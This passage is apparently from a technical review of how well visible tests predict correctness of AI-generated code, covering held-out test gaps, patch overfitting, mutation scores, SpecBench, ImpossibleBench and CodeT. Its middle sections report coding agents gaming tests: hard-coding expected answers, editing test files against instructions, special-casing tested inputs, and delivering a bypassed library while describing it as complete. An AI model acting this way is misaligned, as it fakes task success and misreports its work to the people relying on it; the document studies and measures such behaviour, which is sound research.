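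*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compared how often programs that passed the visible tests failed hidden ones, depending on whether the model had used the visible tests. Five models wrote Python code for 31 security-sensitive tasks, with 465 runs in each condition. The hidden tests covered different kinds of input and attack from the visible ones. When the models saw only the written requirement, 213 programs passed all the visible tests, and 12 of these (5.6%) failed a hidden test. When the models saw the visible tests before writing, 389 programs passed them all, and 73 of these (18.8%) failed a hidden test. The failure rate was about 14% when the models saw no tests at first but could revise their code after a failure.

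Showing the tests in advance produced 176 more visible passes, of which 115 also passed the hidden tests and 61 failed them. The models wrote more correct programs, but each visible pass was weaker evidence of correctness. Fitting the code to the tests may be only part of the reason, because seeing the tests probably also helped models pass them on harder tasks, where hidden mistakes are more likely anyway. The counts pool repeated attempts at only 31 tasks, and none of the study's comparisons between methods reached statistical significance.

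### Partial pass rates

If the tests are right, a program that fails even one of them is incorrect, so passing 90% of the tests does not mean a 90% chance of being correct. At best, the 90% estimates the share of inputs that the program handles properly, and only if the tests are random. With nine passes out of ten random tests, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 0.3% to 45%.

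When people choose the tests, the percentage a program passes depends on their choices. Suppose a suite has nine tests with ordinary lists and one with an empty list. A program that crashes only on empty lists scores 90%. If the tester adds 90 more ordinary lists, it scores 99% with the same bug. Another program with correct logic scores 0% because it prints an extra space in every output, even though deleting one character would fix it.

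A useless program can earn partial credit too. Liang and colleagues point out that a program that returns a constant or omits the requested operation may never reach the code that an attacker could exploit, so it can pass every security test. They therefore count a success only when the same program passes both the security and functional tests. On yes-or-no problems, a program that always prints "NO" passes every test whose answer is no. For this reason, AlphaCode's developers evaluated it only on problems with at least five hidden or generated tests and at least two different expected outputs.

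Partial pass rates can help rank candidates when none passes every test. They also make more sense than requiring a full pass when some of the tests may be wrong, as generated tests often are, because a correct program can then fail a few.

### Filtering by example tests

AlphaCode used example tests to choose among its own programs. It generated up to a million programs for each problem but could submit only ten. It ran them all on the example tests and discarded those that failed, which removed more than 99%. The share of problems solved kept growing as AlphaCode generated more programs, but only with this filter.

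OpenAI's Codex gained a lot from the same method on the introductory problems of APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems. With one program per problem, it solved 4.1% of these introductory problems. When it generated 1,000 programs per problem and submitted one that passed the examples, it solved 22.8%, compared with 25.0% when it could submit all 1,000. The filter therefore achieved about nine tenths of the possible gain. On HumanEval, a different benchmark, picking by average log-probability achieved only about a sixth of the possible gain.

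On harder contest problems, the examples were a much weaker guide. AlphaCode's largest model found at least one program that passed the examples for 92% of the problems in its validation set, but it solved only 32% with ten submissions, and grouping the surviving programs by behaviour raised this only to 34%. On about six problems in ten, then, it had programs that passed every visible test but submitted nothing correct. With a million attempts per problem, an average of about 7,300 programs passed the examples, and that many attempts give wrong programs many chances to fit two examples by coincidence.

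DeepMind's researchers also checked how often programs that passed the full test suites were wrong. For each dataset, they took 50 problems that a smaller AlphaCode model had apparently solved and examined one passing program for each by hand.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | Not applicable |
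| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The third column, which *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* calls false positive rates, gives the share of accepted programs that are wrong, or one minus the precision. The figures are for each dataset's whole test suite, and the example tests alone would accept more wrong programs. The 60% for APPS also casts doubt on the Codex results, since many of the programs counted as solutions there may have been wrong.

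DeepMind built the CodeContests dataset for AlphaCode. It reduced the dataset's false positive rate, the share of passing programs that are wrong, from 62% to 4%, partly by adding tests. To create them, the researchers randomly altered existing inputs and kept a new input if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output for it. They also dropped problems with too few tests, so the new tests do not account for the whole improvement. The 4% represents only two programs out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

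Later studies ran the CodeContests tests on other programs. *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the public tests rejected 47% of the wrong programs written by three DeepSeek models, while DeepMind's generated tests rejected 84%. For DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the three, the public tests rejected only 29%, which fits Iyengar's finding that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch. These figures may be unreliable because one of the study's results contradicts its definition of a correct program. It counts a program as correct only if it passes all the tests, but reports that 28% of correct programs failed the public ones.

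Adding tests generally catches more wrong programs. In *OJBench* (2025), another contest benchmark, every model's score fell as the number of tests grew. But incorrect tests reject correct programs, and *CodeContests+* (2025) found many of them in CodeContests. *CodeContests-O* (2026) reports that HardTests, a suite designed to be difficult, rejected 89% of wrong programs but also 32% of correct ones.

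### Patches that pass without fixing the bug

Researchers in automated program repair ran into this problem years before AlphaCode. Their tools start from a program that fails at least one test and search for an edit that makes every test pass. At first, researchers mostly counted any such patch as a success. According to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), they seldom checked whether a patch did what the developers intended. The field now calls a patch that passes the tests "plausible". *ComPass* (2026) defines a plausible patch as correct if it is semantically equivalent to the fix the developers intended, and as overfitting otherwise.

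The distinction became important after Qi and colleagues re-examined the patches from three early tools, GenProg, RSRepair and AE, in 2015. According to *Astor* (2018), the vast majority avoided the bug by deleting functionality. For example, if a program crashes while reading a damaged file, removing the code that reads files stops the crash, and the patch passes as long as no other test needs that code.

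Coding agents can make a subtler version of the same mistake. In the SymPy task about imaginary coordinates, the fault was that, with automatic evaluation off, a function for extracting the imaginary part of any number returned something Python treats as true. Wang and colleagues explain that the developers fixed this by testing explicitly whether the imaginary part was zero. The agent instead switched off the check that raised the error.

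Better visible tests help. Wu and colleagues report that Smith and colleagues used one test suite to guide repairs to small programs and a second, independently written suite to judge them. Patches made with a stronger first suite did better on the second. Patches by novice human programmers also overfitted.

Long and Rinard studied two later tools, SPR and Prophet, and found that wrong patches that passed the visible tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When a tool stopped at an early passing patch, letting it consider more kinds of edit reduced the number of correct repairs it found, partly because it was more likely to reach a wrong patch first.

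The share of plausible patches that are correct varies widely. Of 1,988 plausible patches from PraPR, a tool that tries small predefined edits, researchers labelled only 83 (4.2%) as correct. By contrast, *The Art of Repair* (2025) reports that only 131 (4.0%) of a hand-checked sample of 3,298 plausible patches from language models were overfitting.

The two results come from different experiments, but such a gap can arise even when the tests are equally good, because precision depends on the base rate of correct patches. If a test suite accepts every correct patch and 5% of wrong ones, about 2% of the passing patches are correct for a tool that tries edits almost blindly and gets one in a thousand right. For a tool that gets half of them right, the figure is about 95%. Code that passes the same tests is therefore much more likely to be correct if it comes from a generator that is usually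 right.

### Estimating the strength of a suite

Visible test suites vary widely in strength, which software engineers commonly measure in two ways. Code coverage is the share of the code that the tests run, counted in lines, statements or branches (the possible outcomes of each decision). To compute a mutation score, a tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate change. The score is the share of these copies, called mutants, that fail at least one test.

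This function charges 5 for shipping, or nothing on orders of 50 or more:

```python
def shipping(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Of five example mutants, three change the condition, to `total > 50`, `total >= 51` or `total < 50`. The fourth returns 1 instead of 0, and the fifth returns 6 instead of 5.

| Tests | Statements run | Branches taken | Mutants caught |
|---|---|---|---|
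| An order of 80 costs 0 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 5 |
| The same, and an order of 20 costs 5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 5 |
| The same, and an order of 50 costs 0 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 5 of 5 |
| Orders of 80, 20 and 50, with no check on the result | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 5 |

The last three suites all have full coverage, but one catches every mutant and another catches none. Coverage measures which code the tests run, not whether they check the results. It also can't reveal missing code. If the specification includes free shipping for members and the programmer forgot to implement it, the tests can still run every line.

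Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests*, found a similar pattern when they compared the human-written tests in Python projects with tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 29 real bugs from those projects. Line coverage was similar, at 84.8% for the human tests and 88.5% for the model's, but the human tests detected 5 of the bugs (17.2%) and the model's detected 20 (69%). For example, one function in the study reads subtitle times. Both tests run the line that does the matching, but the human test includes values such as "10" and "7s", while the model's also includes ".5s", which the function wrongly rejects.

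The study supports the claim that two sets of tests can have similar coverage and still differ greatly in their power to detect particular bugs. It does not show that the model writes better tests in general. The model's prompts could include a description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, whereas people wrote the existing tests without knowing about the bug. Bugs that existing tests catch are also less likely to end up in a collection of real bugs, which lowers the bug count for the human-written tests. And the coverage averages include 23 tasks that were not used in the bug count.

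Coverage and mutation scores might still be useful on average. Two well-known studies of earlier test suites found that much of the scores' apparent value came from suite size, since larger suites both score higher and catch more bugs. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, repeated the analysis for tests written by language models. They used 318 Java methods that had once contained a real bug, and 11 models in 13 configurations. For each method, each configuration generated one suite from the buggy version and another from the fixed version, which produced over 100,000 tests in all. A suite counted as detecting the bug if at least one of its tests failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one.

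When the models had seen the fixed code, average branch coverage and mutation score both worked well for comparing models. Across configurations, each had a correlation of 0.86 with the number of bugs the tests detected. Suite size mattered little. These correlations rest on only 13 data points, though, and the relationship was weak among suites from the same model.

When the models had seen the buggy code, coverage had little relation to bug detection in any comparison, partly because models often treat the faulty behaviour as intended and write tests that require it. Zhao and colleagues did not calculate mutation scores in this setting. Mutation testing starts from a suite that the original program passes, so they would have had to remove the tests that had exposed the bug.

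Someone deciding whether to trust a new program is in a similar position, since the code may contain a bug and there is often only one suite to assess. The list of mutants that survive the tests is probably more useful to them than the score. In the shipping example, both mutants that survive the two-test suite change the price of an order of exactly 50, so the tester can see which test is missing. The tester still needs the specification to determine whether that order ships free.

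## Held-out tests and the gap between two pass rates

Coverage and mutation scores describe a test suite, but they don't show how a particular program would do on other tests. A more direct check is to run held-out tests on the finished program. The gap is the pass rate on the visible tests, v, minus the pass rate on the held-out tests, h:

$$\Delta = v - h$$

A program that passes every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones has a gap of 65 percentage points, and its visible score clearly overstates what it can do. A small gap is harder to interpret, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero, and so does one whose only faults are ones that neither suite tests for. The size of the gap also depends on how the tester divided the tests.

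### Random splits and splits by kind

The simplest method is to set aside a random part of an existing test suite. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) did this with 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a public collection of contest problems. It held out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the coding agents. Because the visible and held-out tests come from the same pool, a program written without seeing either should pass both at the same rate, apart from chance. A gap larger than chance suggests that the visible tests influenced the program.

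A random split into visible and held-out tests can't reveal faults that the whole suite misses. If each of a text editor's 100 tests runs only one command, so does each of the 30 held out, and an editor whose undo command breaks after a paste can pass all 100. To find that fault, the tester needs held-out tests of a different kind from the visible ones, such as tests that combine commands.

Liang and colleagues split their security tests into visible and hidden sets by kind. One program that checks web addresses passed every visible test but failed hidden ones with long chains of subdomains, embedded user names or encoded punctuation. Letting a model revise its code after a visible failure did not help with one model and benchmark, because all 55 programs passed the visible tests on the first attempt. Five of them failed hidden tests. *SWE-Gate* (2026) reports a higher failure rate for patches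 to existing software. Of the 644 patches that passed the functional tests, 221 (34.3%) failed a second suite that checks constraints.

Gaps can be extreme when there are few visible cases. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build other agents from a written requirement. On the ten tasks that started from an empty folder, the builder could test its work on two visible cases. Six held-out cases also covered parts of the requirement that those two left out. Runs that finished with at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases averaged 9.9 on the held-out ones. A language model did the grading, so some of this gap may be grading error.

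When tests are split by kind, the held-out tests are often harder as well as unseen. If they are harder, even a program written without seeing any tests will tend to have a gap between its two pass rates. Liang and colleagues compared programs written with and without the visible tests, which helps to separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of seeing the tests.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between scores on provided and hidden cases for 14 recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on long engineering tasks. It scored speed, cost or accuracy on a continuous scale, using the same formula for both sets. Every model did worse on the hidden cases, by an average of 18 points over the 21 tasks where the two scores were comparable. On the nine tasks where both sets came from the same source, the average gap was 10.6 points, and on five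 of them it was at most 3.1. On the other 12, where the hidden cases differed by design, it averaged 23.8 points. Two of those 12 account for most of that figure because they required models to work on machines or regions absent from the provided data. Without them the average is 9.0, so hidden cases that differ by design don't always produce a larger gap.

### How a held-out suite wears out

A test suite is held out only while its results don't influence the program. Suppose a developer runs 20 versions of a program on 100 random held-out tests, and each version handles 70% of inputs correctly. If the versions fail independently, the best one will score about 78% on average, by luck. A developer who keeps that version and reports its score overstates its quality by about eight points, even without reading any of the tests.

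Fixing the faults that held-out tests reveal uses up the held-out suite faster. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) describes a method in which one model writes tests from a specification and a second revises an agent's instructions until the visible tests pass. The method keeps 30–60% of the tests hidden. For benchmarking, it reports only the hidden results. In production, any hidden test that fails becomes visible, and the second model revises the instructions again. This improves the product, but only the tests that the previous version passed stay hidden, so they will make the next version look better than it is.

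In the extreme case, the same tests guide every revision. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to improve a program that identifies Quran verses in speech transcripts. The agents kept a change only if it improved the score on a fixed set of 258 recordings. Codex's error was about a tenth of Claude Code's, largely because Codex had written answers for individual recordings into the code. The three Codex programs each contained 19 to 41 verse identifiers, and the three from Claude Code contained none.

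In a second experiment, the researchers added a held-out set and told both agents about it. The memorized answers disappeared, and so did Codex's lead on the visible set. But they also removed the expected answers from the failure reports and isolated the runs from one another, so the held-out set may not have caused the change in the agents' behaviour.

### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) splits the tests for whole programs by kind. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel, with one of about 110,000 lines. The agent receives a written specification, skeleton code and a visible test suite that mostly checks one feature at a time. The held-out suite tests features in combination, as a user would use them. The visible suite averages 59 tests per task and the held-out suite 93, and the reference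 solution passes both.

One task is to build a database that answers queries in SQL. The visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows, and filter groups with `HAVING`. A held-out test can require all three, as in this query, which lists departments with more than five employees:

```sql
SELECT d.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees e JOIN departments d ON e.dept_id = d.id
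GROUP BY d.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 5
```

To answer the query, the program has to join the tables, group the rows by department name, count the rows in each group and drop the small groups. Agents often wrote separate code for each feature. The grouping code then couldn't find `d.name`, because that column came from the join and the two pieces of code shared no record of the available columns. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

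Zhao and colleagues tested Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent that they ran with models from several other companies. An outer program repeatedly asked the agent to improve its code, using one of three search strategies. Linear search continues from the latest version and submits the last one. Autoresearch also follows a single chain but keeps the version that scores highest on the visible tests. AIDE builds a tree of versions and branches from the highest-scoring one.

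Across about 2,000 runs, visible scores were close to the maximum in most settings, while held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code had gaps of 43–48 points between the two under all three strategies. With Codex, AIDE had the best held-out score and Autoresearch had the largest gap, but with OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap.

Larger programs had larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution, though size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of interactions between features grows faster than the number of tests for single features. Ten features form 45 pairs, for example, and a hundred form 4,950. The visible suites also barely grew with program size. They averaged 53 tests for references under 10,000 lines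 and 54 for those over 25,000, although the larger references were about nine times as long. Part of the trend may therefore reflect fewer visible tests per line of code.

Stronger models had smaller gaps, although none reached zero. Zhao and colleagues measured strength with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, which is a crude guide to programming ability. Their result is compatible with Iyengar's finding that tests accept more of a strong model's wrong programs. A stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, which shrinks its average gap, but the ones it does write are harder to catch.

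The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and in several settings the largest gaps grew as the search continued. One AIDE run on the C compiler task shows why more search did not remove the gap. The agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It also wrote a program that stored the outputs the visible tests expected, which passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the held-out ones. AIDE could only compare visible scores, so it chose the program with the stored answers.

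Adding visible tests that combine features had mixed results. It cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the SQL task, but the gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others. Such tests help only if the agent can make the combined features work.

### Bugs, overfitting and reward hacking

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive value as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task. But a gap can also come from an ordinary bug or from overfitting. An overfitted program does better on the visible tests than on other tests of the same kind because someone used the visible results to revise or select it.

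| Cause | Example | What would help identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | The author forgets that a list can be empty | Programs written without the visible tests fail in the same way |
| Overfitting | A developer keeps the luckiest of 20 versions | A gap larger than chance on a random split |
| Reward hacking | The program stores the visible answers | The code, or the record of how the agent wrote it |

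The categories overlap, since stored answers are also an extreme form of overfitting. Zhao and colleagues' inspection of the programs suggests that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more failures came from features that did not work together or from missed edge cases. Zhao and colleagues also say the SQL failure was not deliberate hacking.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and that nobody had optimized for SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the 14.5-point gap came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted, such as one with a `break` statement outside any loop. The public suite used to develop the compiler contained only valid programs. The researchers present the gap as reward hacking under human guidance, but a requirement that the public suite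 didn't test explains it just as well. Of the 299 held-out tests, 61 check that the compiler rejects invalid code, so a compiler that handled every valid program and rejected nothing would have a gap of about 20 points.

A gap between the two pass rates shows reward hacking only when the visible test checks everything that matters. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) meets this condition with an arithmetic game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the problem file and the test file. The original test checks the rules completely, so a wrong answer can pass only if the model has changed one of the files. The paper therefore defines reward hacking as passing the test the model submits but failing on the original problem.

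On HumanEval, they showed models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest, but they did not use that definition. They warn that ordinary mistakes can also make a program pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, so this result alone is not evidence of reward hacking. Instead, they had a language model check each program for values copied from the visible tests or fixed answers that would not work on other inputs. Its verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with human labels.

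EvilGenie shows how often the two kinds of evidence disagree. Gabor and colleagues used language models and human review to classify programs by Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI on the 145 problems with unambiguous tests. A heuristic solution here works for many inputs but does not solve the general problem. For example, it might always return the most common answer for large inputs. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and exclude six Gemini runs that deleted or changed the test files.

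| Type of program | Passed both suites | Passed visible tests only | Failed a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Heuristic solution | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Hard-coded test answers | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Of the nine programs that passed only the visible tests, four were honest attempts that each failed just one held-out test. Three heuristic solutions passed both suites because the whole pool of tests was weak in the same place. Most of the shortcuts failed the visible tests, so a study that examines only programs that pass the visible tests but fail the held-out ones would miss them. These counts are small, and the reviewers did not read every program the judges considered legitimate.

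Language models reviewed all 2,912 OWE-Bench runs, and people checked the runs they flagged. Only 38 runs (1.3%) contained an attempt to raise the score without doing the engineering work, far too few to explain an average gap of 18 points. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the largest gap, 35 points, and the highest rate of attempts, but that rate was only 5.3%. Most of its gap must have come from bugs or from fitting the provided cases too closely.

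### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) takes the opposite approach and makes the tests impossible to pass honestly. It alters the tests for tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench so that they contradict the specification. In one version, a single expected value is wrong, so a function that should return 2 has to return 3 to pass. In another, a new test conflicts with an existing one. The agent has instructions to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if a test is wrong.

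When a task's tests contain one wrong expected value, a correct program must fail them, so every pass is a false acceptance. A bug is an unlikely explanation for a pass, because it would have to produce that wrong value and leave everything else intact. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value, but only 2.9% of the corresponding LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents changed the test files despite instructions not to, and others wrote code that handled the tested case as an exception.

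The pass rates depended heavily on the instructions. On LiveCodeBench tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5 passed 92% under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones. On the SWE-bench equivalent, letting it hand the task to a person cut its pass rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests brought the rates close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks.

These figures measure how often an agent follows the tests when they conflict with the specification. They don't show how many passes on ordinary tasks are illegitimate, because an agent can usually pass ordinary tests honestly. The reason for a violation can also be unclear. In one Django task, the altered test required the code to prefer an outdated option name. *ImpossibleBench* records that Claude Opus 4.1 first wrote the correct version, then reversed it after the test failed and justified the change as backward compatibility.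 Following the tests is also not always a shortcut, because some tasks in ordinary benchmarks, such as the table-of-contents task in SWE-bench Pro, give credit only to programs that depart from the prompt.

### Passing 222 tests without the requested library

An agent can also produce the right behaviour in the wrong place. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild an interactive data table written in React as a reusable library for Angular. React and Angular are both frameworks for web interfaces. Both agents used GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5. The original program, which passed all 222 tests, served as the specification.

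The tests operate a table in a browser, so they need a demonstration application that displays it. In one condition, the agents had no access to the tests. In another, they could run the tests and see each test's name and result but not its code. The instructions in that condition described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". The last condition removed that warning and some other guidance. Each agent made three attempts per condition.

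Ma and colleagues also checked whether the library contained the code for selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation, and whether the demonstration used it.

| Condition | Tests passed, Claude | Tests passed, GPT | Runs with a library part missing or unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Tests, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 6 |
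| Tests, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 221, 221 | 5 of 6 |

The run that scored 161 never used the tests, and its library was genuine. The other 11 runs with access scored 221 or 222, but in seven of them the demonstration contained its own copy of at least one feature, while the library's version was missing or unused. One run delivered no library. To confirm that demonstrations were bypassing the library, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's resizing code in two programs that had passed all 29 resizing tests. One program still passed all 29 because the demonstration did the resizing itself, while the other failed 12.

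More tests of the demonstration's behaviour would not have revealed the problem, because it behaved correctly. A held-out check would have had to use the library from a different application, as the researchers did to score the runs without tests. They wrote a small demonstration for each of those libraries, so differences in that code could have affected the lower scores.

Ma and colleagues do not call this reward hacking, because the tests contained no false targets and the instructions did not make passing them the goal. The seven runs qualify under the broader definition, satisfying the measure without doing the task, because the task was to build a library. It is harder to tell whether the agents knew they were falling short. One wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests a deliberate choice. But its final message described the library as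 complete, and Ma and colleagues think it possible that the agents did not notice what was missing.

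## Tests written by a language model

When nobody has written held-out tests, a language model can write tests in seconds, but some of them will be wrong, and the person using them usually can't tell which.

### Inputs and expected outputs

The oracle problem applies to language models too. A model can easily propose an input, but to give the expected output, it has to solve the task correctly for that input. *DUET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, gave the correct output 65.8% of the time when shown problem descriptions and inputs from LiveCodeBench. Small recent models also struggle. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 35–51% of the tests written by a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model were valid for BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks that draw on many libraries.

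Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, classify generated tests by running each one on a faulty program and on its corrected version. The earlier shipping function, which charges 5 for orders under 50 and nothing for larger ones or for exactly 50, can illustrate their four classes. Suppose the faulty version makes shipping free only when `total > 50`, so it wrongly charges 5 for an order of exactly 50.

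| Generated test | Correct program | Faulty program | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order of 50 costs 0 | Passes | Fails | Fault-revealing |
| An order of 50 costs 5 | Fails | Passes | Fault-enforcing |
| An order of 80 costs 0 | Passes | Passes | Weak |
| An order of 20 costs 0 | Fails | Fails | Invalid |

A generated test can mislead by failing correct code or accepting wrong code, and a fault-enforcing test does both. In the terms of *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), both tests with an order of 50 trigger the fault, because the faulty program's output at that order differs from the correct one, but only the test with the right expected output detects it.

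Even a low rate of wrong expected outputs can make a test suite unreliable. If each test has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, all ten tests in a suite will be right only 35% of the time. The other 65% of suites contain at least one wrong test, so requiring programs to pass every test will reject all correct programs for those tasks.

### CodeT and consensus scoring

One way to cope with wrong tests is to look for programs and tests that agree with each other. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CODET*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, CodeT, which picks one program from many:

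1. A language model writes many programs from the task description.
2. The same model writes many tests. Its prompt contains the description, a function with an empty body and the beginning of an `assert` statement, which the model completes with an input and an expected output.
3. CodeT runs every program on every test.
4. It groups together the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
5. It multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass, and submits any program from the group with the highest score.

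Suppose a model writes seven programs and ten tests, with these results:

| Group | Programs | Tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 9 |

CodeT picks a program from group A, although its programs pass the fewest tests. This choice makes sense under two assumptions that Chen, Zhang and colleagues state: the programs and tests are independent random samples from the model, and wrong programs rarely behave alike by chance. If both assumptions hold, four matching programs are probably correct, and the tests they fail probably have wrong expected outputs.

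The rule favoured the correct programs on a HumanEval problem where the task is to check whether all numbers in a list are below a threshold. A group of 61 correct programs passed 218 tests, for a score of 13,298 (61 × 218). Another 30 programs wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold. They passed 226 tests, so counting passed tests alone would have favoured them, but they scored only 6,780.

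CodeT chooses wrongly when the programs in the largest group share a mistake. If the four programs in group A are all based on the same misreading of the description and the two in group B are correct, CodeT still picks group A. This happened on a HumanEval problem where a list must be sorted in ascending order if the sum of its first and last values is odd, and in descending order if it is even. The description writes this sum as "sum( first index value, last index value)", but the programs in the top group added up every value from the first to the last. For [1, 3, 2], the first and last values add up to 3, so the correct output is [1, 2, 3]. Those programs add all three values, get 6, and return [3, 2, 1].

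Generating more programs doesn't fix a common misreading of the problem, because new programs will contain it at the same rate. The tests may contain it too, since they come from the same model, and each test that does raises the score of the group of programs with that misreading. With a small Codex model, CodeT's top-scoring group was wrong on 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems even though the model had written a correct program. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attributed about 80% of these failures to the model misunderstanding the description, and the rest to causes such as ambiguous wording and missing edge cases.

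In 2022, CodeT raised the share of HumanEval problems solved from 47.0% to 65.8%, using the best Codex model and 100 programs per problem. At least one program was correct on 92.1% of problems, so CodeT achieved about 42% of the possible gain. On CodeContests, with 1,000 programs per problem, the share rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%, about a tenth of the possible gain. Results depended heavily on the quality of the tests. CodeGen, a weaker model, solved 36.7% of HumanEval problems with its own tests and 47.7% with tests from the best Codex model.

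*Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller gains from CodeT, which it tested on ten programs per problem from each of seven models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. On average, CodeT raised the share of problems solved from 75.4% to 79.3% on HumanEval with the EvalPlus tests, and from 56.5% to 61.1% on LiveCodeBench. Both are about a third of the possible gain. On LiveCodeBench the improvement ranged from 0.2 points for Qwen3-14B to 10.1 for Phi-4-reasoning. The paper's own method, which compares the programs' behaviour without generated tests, reached 82.6% and 64.7%. Unlike CodeT, it also discards programs that fail the public examples, so its lead does not show that generated tests are useless.

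### Tests that inherit faults

CodeT generates its tests from the task description, but many tools write tests for code that already exists. If that code is faulty, the tests often check for the faulty behaviour as if it were intended. The code is usually the most detailed account of the task in the prompt, and a model can work out expected outputs from it instead of from the description. If the same model wrote the code, it may also misread the description in the same way when it writes the tests. Many tools then discard or repair any test that the current code fails, which removes the tests that could have exposed a fault.

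In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how seeing the code affects the tests a model writes. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write ten programs for each task in three benchmarks. From the programs that ran but gave wrong outputs, they chose the one for each task that failed the fewest of the benchmark's tests, excluding any that failed more than half. The models then wrote tests from the task description, the faulty code or both.

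Tests written from the description alone detected the most faults with every model. Adding the faulty code to the prompt lowered the detection rate by 9 to 18 percentage points, 13 on average. Removing the description then lowered it by only another 1.9 points, so the models seemed to rely mostly on the code once they had it. Konstantinou and colleagues also simulated an ordinary coding session, in which a model writes a faulty program and the user asks for tests in the same conversation. These tests detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests from a fresh conversation that contained only the description.

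Models that saw the code still did worse than models that saw only the description, even when they were asked to summarize the code first, reason step by step or check their own tests. With self-checking, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374, but its fault detection rate was 7.6 points lower. Line coverage was similar with and without the code. Tests written from the description alone detected more faults even though they often triggered fewer. Their advantage therefore probably came from better expected outputs, although Konstantinou and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of those outputs directly.

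The detection rates are low partly because the study used faults that are hard to find. The study also does not report the other kind of error, how often the tests failed correct programs.

Charoosaei and colleagues studied larger projects. They made small artificial changes to the code in 145 pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python libraries. They kept only faults that the project's tests missed but a model could catch when shown the correct and faulty versions side by side. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests from the code before the pull request and the faulty code after it, without seeing the correct version. It had up to six turns to revise each test until the test passed on the faulty code and covered its target lines.

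Depending on the project, 8–17% of the tests required the faulty behaviour and 2.4–4.8% revealed the fault. Most of the others were weak or invalid. In one SciPy case, the fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call with default settings raised an error, and the generated test required that error. The model could catch all of these faults when given the correct version, so it mainly lacked information about the right behaviour.

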